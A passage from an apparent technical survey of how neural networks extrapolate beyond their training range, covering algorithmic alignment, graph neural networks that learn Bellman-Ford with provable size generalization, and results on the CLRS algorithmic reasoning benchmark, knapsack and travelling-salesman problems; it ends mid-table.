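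Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, combine additive functions with noise inside the nonlinearity. Their training examples vary only one factor at a time, as when researchers test each drug alone, and the model must predict the effect of combinations. To represent interactions, the model adds terms of the form g(β·X + h(ε)) to a sum of one-feature functions. The noise again lets the data cover values of β·X that single factors alone would not reach. If the sum of the interaction terms is strictly monotone in the noise and some other conditions hold, the single-factor data determine the response for every combination within the ranges tested. Šola and colleagues report that plain engression performs poorly on such problems. They acknowledge that neither their networks nor those of the original engression method enforce all the assumptions in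 the theorems.

### Changes that leave the answer alone

A photograph of a cow on the moon is outside the support of any ordinary collection of cow pictures, but its label is easy to give. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, explain such cases with latent variables, hidden causes that we don't observe directly. Their model is

x = g(c, s), y = h(c).

The image x depends on an invariant part c, such as the kind of animal, and a changing part s, such as the background or camera angle. The label y depends only on c. At test time, s takes a value that never occurred in training, while c takes a familiar one. Kong and colleagues call this the minimal change principle. If a method can recover c from the new image, a classifier trained on c does not have to extrapolate.

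Whether c can be recovered depends on how s affects the image. If s changes only a limited number of pixels, as a new background does, the remaining pixels still identify the animal, so c can be recovered however far s is from its training range. If s can change every pixel, as a new camera angle does, the guarantee requires that c take finitely many values, that the images for different values be well separated, and that s stay near its training range.

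Smoothness explains this last requirement. Suppose every cat image that could appear in training is at least a distance D from every such dog image, and an image moves by at most L when s changes by one unit. A cat image with s at a distance δ past the edge of the training range is then within Lδ of a possible training image of a cat, and at least D − Lδ from any of a dog. Giving it the label of the nearest possible training image is therefore correct if δ is below D/(2L). Beyond that, a cat seen from behind might be closer to an image of a dog.

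The theory needs only one unlabelled image from outside the support, and Kong and colleagues used it to improve two existing methods that adapt a trained model to test images. But the theory does not apply when the changing part affects the answer. For example, in 412 + 9, the size of the first number is outside the training range, and the sum depends on it.

### What a user would have to know in advance

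The training data can rule out some of these four assumptions, but a good fit to the data does not establish any of them, because each requires a claim about inputs that nobody has labelled.

| Assumption | What the user must know | What the training data can show |
|---|---|---|
| Linear target | The target stays linear outside the range | Whether the inputs reach every direction, and whether the target is linear inside the range |
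| Sum of separate functions | Which features belong together, and that the groups do not interact in unseen combinations | Whether seen combinations determine the new one, and whether held-out combinations contradict the sum |
| Monotone function with noise inside it | The same function and noise continue past the edge | Whether the quantile curves are sideways shifts of each other |
| Invariant and changing causes | The label does not depend on what changed, and whether the change affects few or all of the measurements | How well separated the classes are inside the range |

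Even a user who has chosen the right kind of model may need data from outside the training support to set it up. Šola and colleagues must choose the number of interaction terms in their model, and they usually choose one. They found that the exact number rarely matters much, but they note that single-factor data alone do not easily reveal this and recommend checking the error on a test set.

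## Building an algorithm's nonlinear steps into the network

Algorithms usually contain steps that a plain ReLU network cannot extrapolate beyond its training range. For instance, a program that finds the shortest route between two towns must compare routes and keep the one with the smallest total length. A designer can build that comparison into the network's architecture, so that the network only has to learn to add road lengths. This relies on algorithmic alignment, the match between the network's structure and an algorithm that solves the problem.

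### Matching modules to steps

A large enough feedforward network can represent any function that a given GNN can, yet GNNs do much better on many reasoning tasks. *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) attributes the difference to how much each part of the network has to learn.

Suppose a network has n learned modules and the target function is g. The functions f₁ to fₙ generate g if putting them in place of the modules makes the network compute g. The network aligns with g at level M if some set of functions generates g and satisfies

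n · max C(fᵢ, ε, δ) ≤ M,

where the maximum is over the n modules. C is the sample complexity, the smallest number of training examples after which the trained module is within ε of fᵢ on a new input with probability at least 1 − δ. A small M means that a few modules, each easy to learn, can do the whole job. Finding the smallest possible M is hard, but *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, points out that any alignment gives a bound, so a reasonably good one may be enough.

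To add up the squared differences between all pairs of ℓ numbers, a GNN with one node per number only has to learn a module for a single squared difference, because its aggregation step does the adding. A plain network has to learn all the terms at once, and the bound on the number of examples it needs is larger by a factor of order ℓ² (400 for 20 numbers).

The main theorem in the 2019 paper states that a network aligned at level M can learn g from M examples, with an error of order ε and a failure probability of order δ. It assumes that the modules are trained one at a time, with correct labels for each module's output. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are not available in practice, and in their experiments they trained whole networks on the final answers alone.

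The results still followed the theory. In one task, the input was a set of treasures and the answer was the difference between the highest and lowest values. A plain network got 9% of the test cases right. Deep Sets, a design that processes each object separately and adds up the results, got 96%. When the researchers sorted the treasures by value first, the plain network got 100%, because it only had to subtract one fixed entry from another.

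All of this concerns interpolation, because the probability in the definition of C is over inputs from the same distribution as the training data. A module can therefore count as easy to learn even if it is wrong on all other inputs. For example, a ReLU module for the squared difference fails outside its training range, as one for x² does.

### Why the remaining steps must be linear

In their 2020 paper on extrapolation, Xu and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter condition, linear algorithmic alignment, which requires all the functions that generate the target to be linear. Hypothesis 1 of the paper is that if such functions exist, then for any ε there is a training set, drawn from a limited support, from which gradient descent with squared loss learns the target to within ε on the whole domain.

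The hypothesis doesn't specify the training set, and the paper proves it only for one simple task. It is based on the idea that ReLU modules can extrapolate linear functions, given varied enough training data, but not most other functions.

All the nonlinear steps must then be built into the architecture or the input features. For multiplication, designers have built logarithms and exponentials into the network, because log a + log b is linear in the two logarithms and its exponential is ab. Other systems include a library of symbolic operations.

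### Bellman-Ford beside a graph network

The standard example is the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from a source node to every other node of a graph. The source starts with the distance 0 and all the other nodes with a very large number. In each round, every node u looks up its neighbours' current distances and updates its own:

new d(u) = min over neighbours v of [ d(v) + w(v,u) ],

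where w(v,u) is the weight, or length, of the edge between them. After k rounds, each node has the length of its shortest route with at most k edges.

A GNN that aggregates with a minimum has almost the same update:

new h(u) = min over neighbours v of M( h(u), h(v), w(v,u) ).

The two are identical if the learned module M ignores its first input and adds the other two. Suppose a node has two neighbours: A, with distance 3 and a connecting edge of weight 4, and B, with distance 7 and a connecting edge of weight 1.

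| | Through A | Through B | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 3 + 4 = 7 | 7 + 1 = 8 | 7 |
| All values × 100 | 300 + 400 = 700 | 700 + 100 = 800 | 700 |

If all the training values were below 10, the second row is far outside the training range, but M still only has to add. Multiplying by 100 moves M's inputs straight outward from the origin, where a ReLU module's output continues in a straight line. An imperfect module also extrapolates reasonably well. If M had learned to add the weight to 1.01 times the distance, it would give 7.03 in the first row and 703 in the second, a relative error of about 0.4% in both.

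Most GNNs aggregate with a sum, so their learned modules have to compute the minimum. If M stays linear, the sum can give the average of the two candidates, 7 and 8 (7.5, or 750 after scaling), but not the smaller one. M could instead output exp(−c) for each candidate c, and a later module could take minus the logarithm of the sum. This gives about 6.7, and a steeper exponential brings the result closer to 7. A ReLU module can approximate both curves inside the training range, but outside that range its approximations become straight lines.

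The minimum of two numbers is linear along every ray from the origin, so a ReLU module that received both candidates together could in principle extrapolate it. But with sum-aggregation, M receives only one neighbour at a time.

A larger graph may have longer distances, which M can handle if it has learned to add. The network also needs enough rounds, because a network with three rounds cannot find a route with four edges.

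Bellman-Ford uses dynamic programming, which solves a problem by repeatedly combining the answers to smaller versions of it. Many classical algorithms have this form, and *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022) argues that GNNs are central to work on learned algorithms because they match it.

Xu and colleagues tested the shortest-path case by training on graphs of 20 to 40 nodes with edge weights from 1 to 5. The test graphs had 50 to 70 nodes and, in the harder version, weights up to 10. The researchers chose source and target nodes close enough together for the networks' three rounds to suffice. GNNs that used a minimum in both the aggregation and the readout extrapolated much better than GNNs that used sums. The difference was smaller inside the training range.

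The extrapolation error also depended on how densely the training graphs were connected, and was highest for very sparse and very dense graphs. The researchers suspect that such graphs lead the network to degenerate solutions. In a tree, for example, only one route between two nodes doesn't double back, so the labels contain little information about how to choose between routes.

### Maximum degree, where there is a proof

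Xu and colleagues prove their hypothesis for a simpler task, in which the network has to output the largest degree in the graph (a node's degree is its number of neighbours). This takes one round of counting neighbours, then a maximum over all the nodes.

Corollary 1 states that GNNs with sum-aggregation and a sum readout do not extrapolate well when finding a graph's maximum degree. The last module would have to learn a nonlinear function, but it becomes linear outside the training range. The one-round networks that the researchers tested have a more basic problem when all nodes have the same input feature. Each node's sum is then its degree times a fixed vector, so the total over all nodes depends only on the number of edges. A path of four nodes and a star with three arms both have three edges, so the network gives the same answer for both, although their maximum degrees are 2 and 3.

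Theorem 3 concerns a one-layer GNN with a maximum as its readout, in the NTK regime, on graphs whose nodes all have the same feature. For each training graph, write down four numbers:

- the largest degree;
- the smallest degree;
- the largest degree times the number of nodes that have it;
- the smallest degree times the number of nodes that have it.

If four of these lists are linearly independent, they span all four dimensions, and the trained network outputs the correct maximum degree for any graph.

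The smallest degree appears because the random starting weights can be negative, and a negative weight turns a maximum into a minimum. The trained function is therefore a weighted sum of the four numbers. Four training graphs determine the weights if their lists of these numbers are linearly independent, and the weights are 1 for the largest degree and 0 for the rest. Very small graphs are enough. A star with three arms gives (3, 1, 3, 3), a path of three nodes (2, 1, 2, 2), a path of four nodes (2, 1, 4, 2) and a triangle (2, 2, 6, 6), and these lists are linearly independent.

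A training set containing only paths fails the condition, because every path of three or more nodes has a largest degree of 2 and a smallest degree of 1. A network that always output 2 would fit this training set perfectly. Cycles, ladders and graphs in which every node has degree 4 fail for similar reasons.

In the experiments, the training graphs had 20 to 30 nodes and the test graphs had 50 to 100. Networks with a maximum readout had higher errors after training on cycles, ladders or graphs of constant degree 4 than after training on trees or random graphs of varied density. They also extrapolated well after training on complete graphs, in which every node is joined to every other. The paper presents this as a prediction of Theorem 3, but complete graphs don't meet the theorem's condition, since their largest and smallest degrees are always equal, so the condition, though sufficient, is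 apparently not necessary.

### Gravity as an input feature

For the n-body problem, Xu and colleagues put the nonlinearity in the input features. The task is to predict the velocity of each star in a small system a moment later. By Newton's law, the new velocity of star i is approximately

vᵢ + C·dt · Σ mⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) / ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖³,

where m is mass, x is position, v is velocity, C is a constant, dt is the length of the time step, and the sum runs over all the other stars j.

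In the original setup, each node holds a star's mass, position and velocity, and the edges hold zeros. The learned modules must compute the fraction, which is far from linear in the positions. In the improved version, the researchers computed the whole fraction, including the mass, and put it on the edge between the two stars. The new features add no information, because they are calculated from the old ones, but the network now only has to add them up, multiply by a constant and add the current velocity.

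The training systems had three stars, with a central star of 100 kg and at least 30 metres between any two. In one test set the stars were 1 to 20 metres apart, and in another all the masses came from a range twice as high. The networks extrapolated poorly to new distances and masses with the original features, but considerably better with the improved ones.

Unlike the sine and cosine features for a periodic function, the improved features don't bring the test inputs back into the training range. The size of the central star's edge feature is its mass divided by the squared distance. This is at most 100/900, or about 0.11, in training, but 100 at a distance of one metre. The modules may have to extrapolate to 900 times the training maximum, but along a straight line.

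### A guarantee for shortest paths

Hypothesis 1 leaves open whether a trained network with the right architecture has learned the right linear steps. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) answer this for Bellman-Ford in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, proving that a low enough loss on a few small graphs guarantees nearly correct answers on graphs of any size.

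Their architecture, the MinAgg GNN, updates each node v by

new h(v) = U( min over u of A( h(u), w(u,v) ), h(v) ).

Each round of the GNN has its own A and U, which are ReLU networks with m layers each. The minimum includes v itself, with an edge of weight zero. All edge weights are nonnegative. The source starts at 0 and every other node starts at β, a number larger than the sum of all edge weights in any graph considered. The GNN has L rounds and must reproduce K steps of Bellman-Ford, with L at least K.

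A toy version with one round and a single unit in each module shows how a few graphs can determine the answer. When its units are on, this network computes

r · min( p·d + q·w + c₁ ) + c₂,

where d is a neighbour's distance, w is the edge weight, and the other five letters are learned parameters. It performs a Bellman-Ford step exactly when rp = rq = 1 and r·c₁ + c₂ = 0. The parameters are not unique (p = q = 2 with r = ½ works as well as all three equal to 1), but the function is. Nerem and colleagues use eight training graphs, each a path with one or two edges. If the error at every node of these graphs is below ε/20, the network's output on any other graph is correct to within a factor of 1 ± ε, plus or minus ε.

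A full-sized network has many spare units and could fit a few small graphs in other ways. The main theorem therefore adds a penalty for every parameter that isn't zero:

loss = average absolute error + η · (number of non-zero parameters).

The average is over the M nodes in the training graphs that the source has reached. The training set must include certain graphs, most of them paths with K + 1 edges. Nearly all the edges in these paths have weight 0, but the first edge takes weights from 0 to 2K and one other edge has weight 0 or 2K + 1.

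Nerem and colleagues show that a network can carry out K steps of Bellman-Ford perfectly with mL + mK + K non-zero parameters, and that no network with fewer can fit the training graphs well. Every layer of every U needs at least one non-zero parameter to pass a number on. In K of the rounds, every layer of A also needs at least one, and its first layer needs a second because it has to use both the distance and the edge weight. For two rounds, two steps and two-layer modules, the minimum is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, so the lowest possible loss is 10η.

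The theorem applies when the loss is within ε of its minimum and 0 < ε < η < 1/(2M(mL + mK + K)). On every graph with total edge weight below β, the output at each node then satisfies

(1 − Mε) · true distance ≤ output ≤ (1 + Mε) · true distance,

where the true distance is the shortest one with at most K edges.

The proof relies heavily on the penalty. In the example, an eleventh non-zero parameter would add η to the loss, which is more than the permitted ε, so a qualifying network has exactly ten. With so few, its update reduces to a minimum over sums of a distance and an edge weight, up to scaling factors. The training error limits these factors, because it is at most ε on average over M nodes and so at most Mε at any one node. If M were 100, η would have to be below 1/2000, and a loss within 0.0001 of the minimum would guarantee distances correct to 1%.

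A user can check this condition without any labelled large graphs, because the formula gives the minimum loss. The theorem also covers networks of ordinary width and does not rely on the NTK regime. But it doesn't show that training will reach such a low loss.

Gradient descent cannot minimize a count of non-zero parameters, so Nerem and colleagues penalized the sum of the parameters' absolute values instead. They trained networks with two rounds and 64 hidden units per module on two steps of Bellman-Ford, with and without this penalty. The 200 test graphs included complete graphs with up to 200 nodes and dense random graphs. The average relative error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. In the penalized network, the first round computed a multiple of the correct distance and the second divided by the same factor, as the theory allows.

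They also tested sparse random graphs of increasing size. For the last two rows below, they ran the two-step network three times in a row to get six steps.

| Steps and training | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, no penalty | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| Two steps, penalty | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| Six steps, no penalty | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |
| Six steps, penalty | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |

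Even without the penalty, the two-step error barely depends on graph size, so the architecture alone seems to provide much of the size generalization here. The penalty matters more when the network runs repeatedly. Without it, the error after six steps is three to five times the error after two.

He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, repeated the training set-up and ranked the trained network's 18,240 connections by several methods. All but one of these methods picked out the ten parameters that the theorem predicts. However, the network gave good answers on larger graphs long before training had pruned it down to these ten, so a network can do well on tests without having reached the form that the theorem covers.

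He and colleagues also trained a network on Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search together. Breadth-first search finds which nodes the source can reach, and the network learned to determine this from the shortest-path distance instead of computing it separately.

Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, point out that the 2025 theorem covers only one algorithm and that its penalty is not differentiable. For Bellman-Ford, they prove a version with a differentiable penalty and a smaller training set. Their criticism is not fully independent, since Nerem co-wrote this paper and Yusu Wang co-wrote all three papers.

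They also give a more general guarantee, which covers minimum spanning trees and some dynamic programming problems, such as choosing the most valuable items that fit in a knapsack. It assumes that the target changes by at most B per unit of distance between input graphs, for a suitable distance measure. The training set must contain a graph within a distance r of every possible input, and the loss penalizes networks that could change faster than B. If the penalty is zero, the error on any input is at most the error at the nearest training graph plus 2Br, because the network and the target can each change by at most Br between the two graphs.

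This works for graphs of unlimited size because, under some measures of distance, a finite set of graphs can include at least one that is close to any other graph. But the user must know a value for B, and the input features must stay within a bounded range, so it wouldn't cover the example in which all values grow by a factor of 100. Wittig and colleagues also prove that standard GNNs cannot learn some algorithms, and they propose more expressive designs for those.

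### How much is left to learn

When a graph's edge weights are known, a designer who knows that shortest paths need a minimum over sums has no need to train a network. They could write the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which is exact. Wittig and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe such algorithms as a controlled setting for studying what networks can learn, not as a replacement for existing solvers.

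Even when the minimum is built into the network, training still has to find the right weights. Suppose a module multiplies a neighbour's distance by one learned number and the edge weight by another, adds the results, and takes the minimum over all neighbours. If both numbers are 1, it performs a Bellman-Ford step. If they are 1 and 0, it finds the smallest distance held by any neighbour, and if they are 0 and 1, it finds the shortest adjoining edge. In a network like the one that He and colleagues examined, training has to find the right numbers among thousands of connections.

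The data can also supply quantities that the designer doesn't know. In the 2019 paper, Xu and colleagues used a game in which a player looks for the shortest path to a monster, but the network has to learn the weight of each move from examples. A programmer could not have applied Bellman-Ford directly without those weights. GNNs with four rounds reached 94% accuracy on new games from the same distribution. In the n-body experiment, by contrast, the designer supplied the law of gravity except for a constant.

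What the designer has to know in advance is considerable:

- that the problem breaks down into repeated local updates;
- which operation combines the neighbours;
- which features make the remaining steps linear;
- how many rounds the answer requires;
- which training graphs rule out the wrong solutions.

Knowing an algorithm may not be enough if it is slow. The subset sum problem is to decide whether some of the given numbers add up to zero. No fast method is known, and GNNs did poorly on this problem. Xu and colleagues built a network that applies a learned check to every subset, and it reached 98% accuracy. But the number of subsets doubles with every added number, so 40 numbers have about a trillion subsets.

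Both papers by Xu's group suggest searching over possible architectures when the designer doesn't know the structure. In the 2020 experiments, building in the right operation made much less difference inside the training range than outside it, so a search that scores architectures on held-out training data could easily choose the sum when the problem needs a minimum. To choose reliably, the search would need some correct answers from outside the training range.

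## Measuring size generalization on classical algorithms

The guarantees above cover shortest paths and a few related problems, but not sorting, searching or string matching. For those, researchers measure size generalization directly by training a network on small inputs and counting its correct answers on larger ones. The network is usually a neural algorithmic reasoner, which learns to carry out a classical algorithm step by step.

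Most groups use the benchmark introduced in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022). It contains 30 algorithms from *Introduction to Algorithms*, the textbook by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein (CLRS). Twelve work on graphs and four sort lists. The others cover searching, geometry, dynamic programming, string matching, greedy methods (which take the option that looks best at each step) and one divide-and-conquer algorithm that finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum.

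### Training on the intermediate steps

Insertion sort sorts the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 by moving one number at a time into its place among the numbers before it. The list becomes 2, 5, 4, 3, 1, then 2, 4, 5, 3, 1, then 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 and finally 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The benchmark represents each number as a node that points to the node before it in the current list, so sorting means redirecting pointers. The intermediate pointers are hints, which are training labels for the intermediate states of an algorithm. Two more hints mark the moving number and its destination.

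The network has an encoder, a processor and a decoder. The encoder turns the input and the current hints into a list of numbers for each node and edge. The processor, usually a GNN that takes a maximum over all the nodes, carries out one step. The decoder uses the result to predict the next hints, or the final answer on the last step. The predicted hints go back into the encoder for the next step. During training, the loss includes errors in both the hints and the answer.

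Hints narrow down what the network can learn. All four sorting algorithms give the same output for the same list, and a shortcut that only works on short lists might match them on those lists. Veličković and colleagues point out that a few inputs and outputs may not be enough to identify the algorithm.

At test time the network receives no correct hints and has to work from its own predictions, so an early mistake can cause errors in later steps. The benchmark does help by running the network for the number of steps that the real algorithm took, so the network doesn't have to decide when to stop.

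### What the score measures

For each algorithm, the standard training set has 1,000 inputs of 16 nodes, and the test set has 32 inputs of 64 nodes. String matching uses 20 nodes for training and 80 for testing. The numbers in the inputs, such as edge weights and list entries, lie between 0 and 1 in both sets. The test inputs therefore have more nodes but not larger values, although intermediate quantities such as sums can still grow.

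Veličković and colleagues left out algorithms with numerical outputs because the score could depend on how a network represents numbers. They represent the answer to a shortest-path problem as pointers from each node to the previous node on its route. A network that overestimated every distance by 30% would get a perfect score on this task, but would have a relative error of 0.3 in the Bellman-Ford experiments of Nerem and colleagues.

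The benchmark reports a micro-F1 score. For pointers, this is simply the share of nodes that point to the right place. For yes/no labels it is

2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct yeses, FP the number of wrong yeses and FN the number of missed ones, counted over all nodes. A high score can still mean that most complete answers are wrong. If a network gets 97% of its pointers right and its errors are independent, only about 14% of its answers on 64 nodes have no mistake at all. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share may be higher.

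### Near-perfect scores at training size

The first round of tests covered five designs. The strongest at the training size was a message-passing GNN of the kind described above, with every node connected to every other. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) lists this network's scores at that size, and *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* (Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) lists its scores on the larger test inputs.

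| Algorithm | Training size | Four times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100% | 99.9% |
| Bellman-Ford | 99.5% | 92.0% |
| Topological sort | 100% | 52.6% |
| Quicksort | 95.7% | 11.3% |
| Depth-first search | 100% | 6.5% |
| Naïve string matching | 100% | 3.9% |
| Average of all 30 | 96.6% | 51.0% |

Four of these six scores were perfect at the training size, but on larger inputs those four ranged from 4% to almost 100%. The left column is practically useless for predicting the right one, and doesn't even rank the designs correctly. Pointer graph networks, which send messages only along the edges that the input or the hints mark as relevant, averaged 89.5% at the training size, seven points below the message-passing network. On larger inputs they averaged 52.3%, slightly above it.

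Scores on the larger inputs also need a baseline. Deep Sets, in which nodes exchange no messages, scored 75% on greedy algorithms and 66% on dynamic programming, compared with 76% and 71% for pointer graph networks. On these two classes of algorithms, a score of 70% is weak evidence that a network has learned the algorithm.

### Scores by class since 2022

The table gives the average score on inputs four times the training size. The number of algorithms in each class is in brackets.

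| Class | Pointer graph network (2022) | Triplet-GMPNN (2022) | ReNAR (2026) | FloydNet (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs (12) | 60.3% | 81.4% | 93.8% | 98.6% |
| Sorting (4) | 15.5% | 60.4% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Searching (3) | 56.1% | 58.6% | 58.9% | 91.6% |
| Dynamic programming (3) | 70.6% | 82.0% | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| Geometry (3) | 61.2% | 94.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| Greedy (2) | 75.8% | 91.2% | 93.1% | 93.2% |
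| Strings (2) | 2.0% | 49.1% | 62.7% | 99.7% |
| Divide and conquer (1) | 65.2% | 76.4% | 79.2% | 86.2% |
| Average of all 30 | 52.3% | 76.0% | 87.1% | 96.6% |

Some papers average over the eight classes instead of the 30 algorithms, which gives 50.8% for the pointer graph network and 74.1% for Triplet-GMPNN.

Ibarz and colleagues designed Triplet-GMPNN. Many of their changes stop the network from relying on accidental features of the training set. They generated new training examples continuously, varied the graph density and the input size (up to 16), and replaced evenly spaced position labels with random ones that kept the same order. They also stopped feeding correct hints into the network during training, which earlier work had done half the time. In an experiment that trained one network on all 30 algorithms, this last change had the largest effect.

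Other changes follow the idea of algorithmic alignment. Many algorithms update only a few nodes per step, so the researchers added a gate that leaves a node unchanged by default. For sorting, they forced the output to be a permutation of the input. They also added messages between triplets of nodes, for algorithms such as Floyd-Warshall, which finds the shortest distance between every pair of nodes by repeating

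new d(i,j) = min over k of [ d(i,k) + d(k,j) ].

The triplets were meant for exactly this update, yet the score on Floyd-Warshall rose only from 29% to 49%, while it rose much more on other algorithms. Evidently, aligning the architecture with the algorithm didn't ensure that the trained network used the structure as intended.

*Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReNAR, which keeps the Triplet-GMPNN processor but changes the encoder. During training, an extra decoder is trained to recover the current hints from the encoder's output alone, which penalizes the encoder for losing information. ReNAR also adds a GNN layer to the encoder. With the usual linear encoder, the reconstruction task brought marginal gains on only some algorithms.

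A second version, M-ReNAR, hides some of the hints and trains the encoder to fill them in from the rest. In depth-first search, for example, if a node has a discovery time but no finishing time, the search must still be exploring it. This version averaged 88.4%, but Huang and colleagues tried five masking ratios and reported the best results, so the figure somewhat overstates its performance.

FloydNet stores information on pairs of nodes instead of single nodes. Each layer updates the pair (i, k) by combining the information for (i, j) and (j, k), for every node j, with learned weights. This resembles the Floyd-Warshall update, and FloydNet scores 96% on that algorithm. The computation per layer grows with the cube of the number of nodes, so a layer needs 4,096 times as much computation on 256 nodes as on 16.

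The headline average of 96.6% depends partly on training with an unlimited supply of new examples. With the benchmark's fixed training set, the average was 90.1%, and the score on the Knuth-Morris-Pratt string matcher was 27% instead of 99%. Yu and colleagues also trained versions with and without hints, and for nearly every algorithm the headline average uses the version with the higher test score. If the version without hints is used for every algorithm, the average is 94.8%.

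Most of the versions in the headline result had no hints. Without hints, the four sorting algorithms are the same task because they have the same inputs and outputs. FloydNet's four perfect scores on sorting are therefore closer to one success than to four. The networks learned to sort lists of 64 numbers, but not necessarily by quicksort or heapsort. The same applies to the two string matchers.

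It is still unclear whether hints help. In FloydNet, they raised the score on depth-first search from 75% to 100% but lowered it on binary search from 94% to 25%. Hints use a lot of memory, so the networks with hints had only 8 layers, compared with 32 to 80 for those without. Part of the difference in scores may therefore come from depth.

### One model with three different scores

Comparisons between papers are less reliable than they look in a table, because reported scores for the same model vary. Triplet-GMPNN averages 76.0% in the paper that introduced it, 80.0% in the comparison by Yu and colleagues and 83.6% in the one by Huang and colleagues. Its scores on depth-first search in those papers are 48%, 100% and about 60%, respectively.

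The gap of nearly eight points is more than twice ReNAR's improvement over Triplet-GMPNN within its own paper, from 83.6% to 87.1%. That comparison within one paper is better evidence for ReNAR than comparing its 87.1% with Triplet-GMPNN's original 76.0%, which would make the gain look about three times as large.

The groups also differ in how they train and score. Ibarz and colleagues trained each network for 10,000 steps and averaged ten runs. Yu and colleagues used up to 80,000 steps, three runs and the deepest network that fit in memory. Huang and colleagues averaged four runs of 10,000 steps. They say they follow the standard evaluation but describe their score as an average over all hints at each step, while the original benchmark scores the final answer.

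### Beyond 64 nodes

A factor of four is a modest extrapolation. SALSA-CLRS, a benchmark that Minder and colleagues published in 2023, uses sparse graphs and much larger sizes. Yu and colleagues took networks trained on 16 nodes and tested them on random graphs with 160, one of the SALSA-CLRS sizes. They measured the share of nodes for which the network gave the right answer.

| Network | Breadth-first search | Dijkstra | Minimum spanning tree | Depth-first search |
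|---|---|---|---|---|
| FloydNet without hints | 100% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 60.6% |
| FloydNet with hints | 100% | 75.2% | 38.9% | 26.4% |
| Pointer graph network without hints | 99.5% | 97.2% | 84.6% | 29.9% |

Dijkstra's algorithm finds shortest paths, and a minimum spanning tree is the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes. With hints, FloydNet had scored 100% on depth-first search at 64 nodes, and close to 100% on one of the two spanning-tree algorithms. The drop is too large to be explained by differences between the two tests. A perfect score did not carry over from four times the training size to ten times, just as it had not from the training size to four times.

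The older pointer graph network is nearly as good as FloydNet on breadth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm. This suggests that almost any GNN that takes a maximum can easily extrapolate on these problems, and that FloydNet's advantage is on other problems. Yu and colleagues also ran tests with up to 256 nodes, and the networks trained without hints again generally did better.

Language models can take the same tests, but their scores may measure how well they write programs. Yu and colleagues cite 2024 work by McLeish and colleagues in which ChatGPT solved CLRS tasks with Python. A correct program works at any size, so such a result doesn't show that the network itself can carry out more steps than it saw in training.

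### Knapsack and the travelling salesman

The benchmark leaves out NP-hard problems, for which no fast exact algorithm is known, because its designers wanted reliably correct answers for large inputs. Two groups have tried such problems anyway.

*KNARsack* (Požgaj, Georgiev and colleagues, 2025) studies the knapsack problem, in which the total weight of the chosen items can't exceed a capacity C. If the weights are whole numbers, dynamic programming solves it by filling in a table with a row for each item and a column for each capacity from 0 to C. Each cell holds the best value possible with the items so far within that column's capacity. The running time grows with C, so the method is practical unless C is enormous.

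Two networks split the work. The first fills in the table row by row and records in each cell whether to take the current item. The second reads these decisions backwards to recover the selection. A single network for both tasks was too unstable to train. The second network also did better on large problems when the item values were left out of its input. It doesn't need them, and with them it seemed to learn a shortcut instead of following the table.

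Each item's value stays between 0 and 1, but a problem with more items can have a larger total value than any in training. Ordinary processors performed poorly on these larger totals, so Požgaj and colleagues used a homogeneous processor, whose decisions don't depend on the scale of the values. They trained on at most 16 items and a capacity of at most 16, and measured micro-F1 and the share of problems where the selection was exactly right.

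| Items, capacity | Direct prediction: F1, exact | Ordinary processor: F1, exact | Homogeneous processor: F1, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 16 | 0.89, 39% | 0.99, 91% | 0.99, 90% |
| 16, 64 | 0.94, 25% | 0.79, 44% | 0.92, 50% |
| 64, 16 | 0.84, 3% | 0.82, 14% | 0.94, 62% |
| 32, 32 | 0.66, 0% | 0.85, 18% | 0.93, 51% |
| 64, 64 | 0.54, 0% | 0.45, 0% | 0.67, 0% |

The homogeneous processor made a large difference when only the number of items or only the capacity grew. When both grew fourfold, none of the networks solved any problem exactly. Replacing the second network with an exact procedure raised the F1 score to 0.77 but left the exact matches at zero, so the tables must already have contained errors that changed the solutions.

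The second row shows that F1 can be misleading. The direct network, which sees only the items and the capacity and learns without hints, has the best F1 score in that row. But 16 items with weights from 1 to 8 weigh 72 on average, so nearly all of them fit into a capacity of 64. By a rough estimate, a rule that always packs everything would have an F1 score of about 0.94 and be exactly right about a fifth of the time. The direct network's scores were also identical in all three runs, as we would expect if it had learned that rule.

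Yu and colleagues had more success with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They trained FloydNet on problems with up to 100 cities and random whole-number distances, then tested it on 101 to 200 cities. With ten attempts per problem, it found an optimal tour in 99.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for Linkern, a standard heuristic program. Such distances often allow several optimal tours, which makes the task easier. On problems selected to reduce this effect, FloydNet found the optimum in 92.6% of cases, and in 88.3% of those with 180 to 200 cities. When the distances came from points on a map, it did about as well as Linkern.

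This is a remarkable result for an NP-hard problem, but the test inputs were at most twice the training size. The researchers used an exact solver to produce the training answers, which took over a million processor-core hours for 40 million problems. This was feasible because problems of these sizes can still be solved exactly. Most of FloydNet's failures were incomplete tours, which a user could detect without knowing the optimum.

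### Reliable algorithms and lucky runs

Yu and colleagues compare five designs. They train one of them, FloydNet, both on the fixed training set and on unlimited examples, which gives six scores for each algorithm. The range of these scores at 64 nodes (80 for strings) shows which algorithms extrapolate regardless of design.

| Algorithm | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
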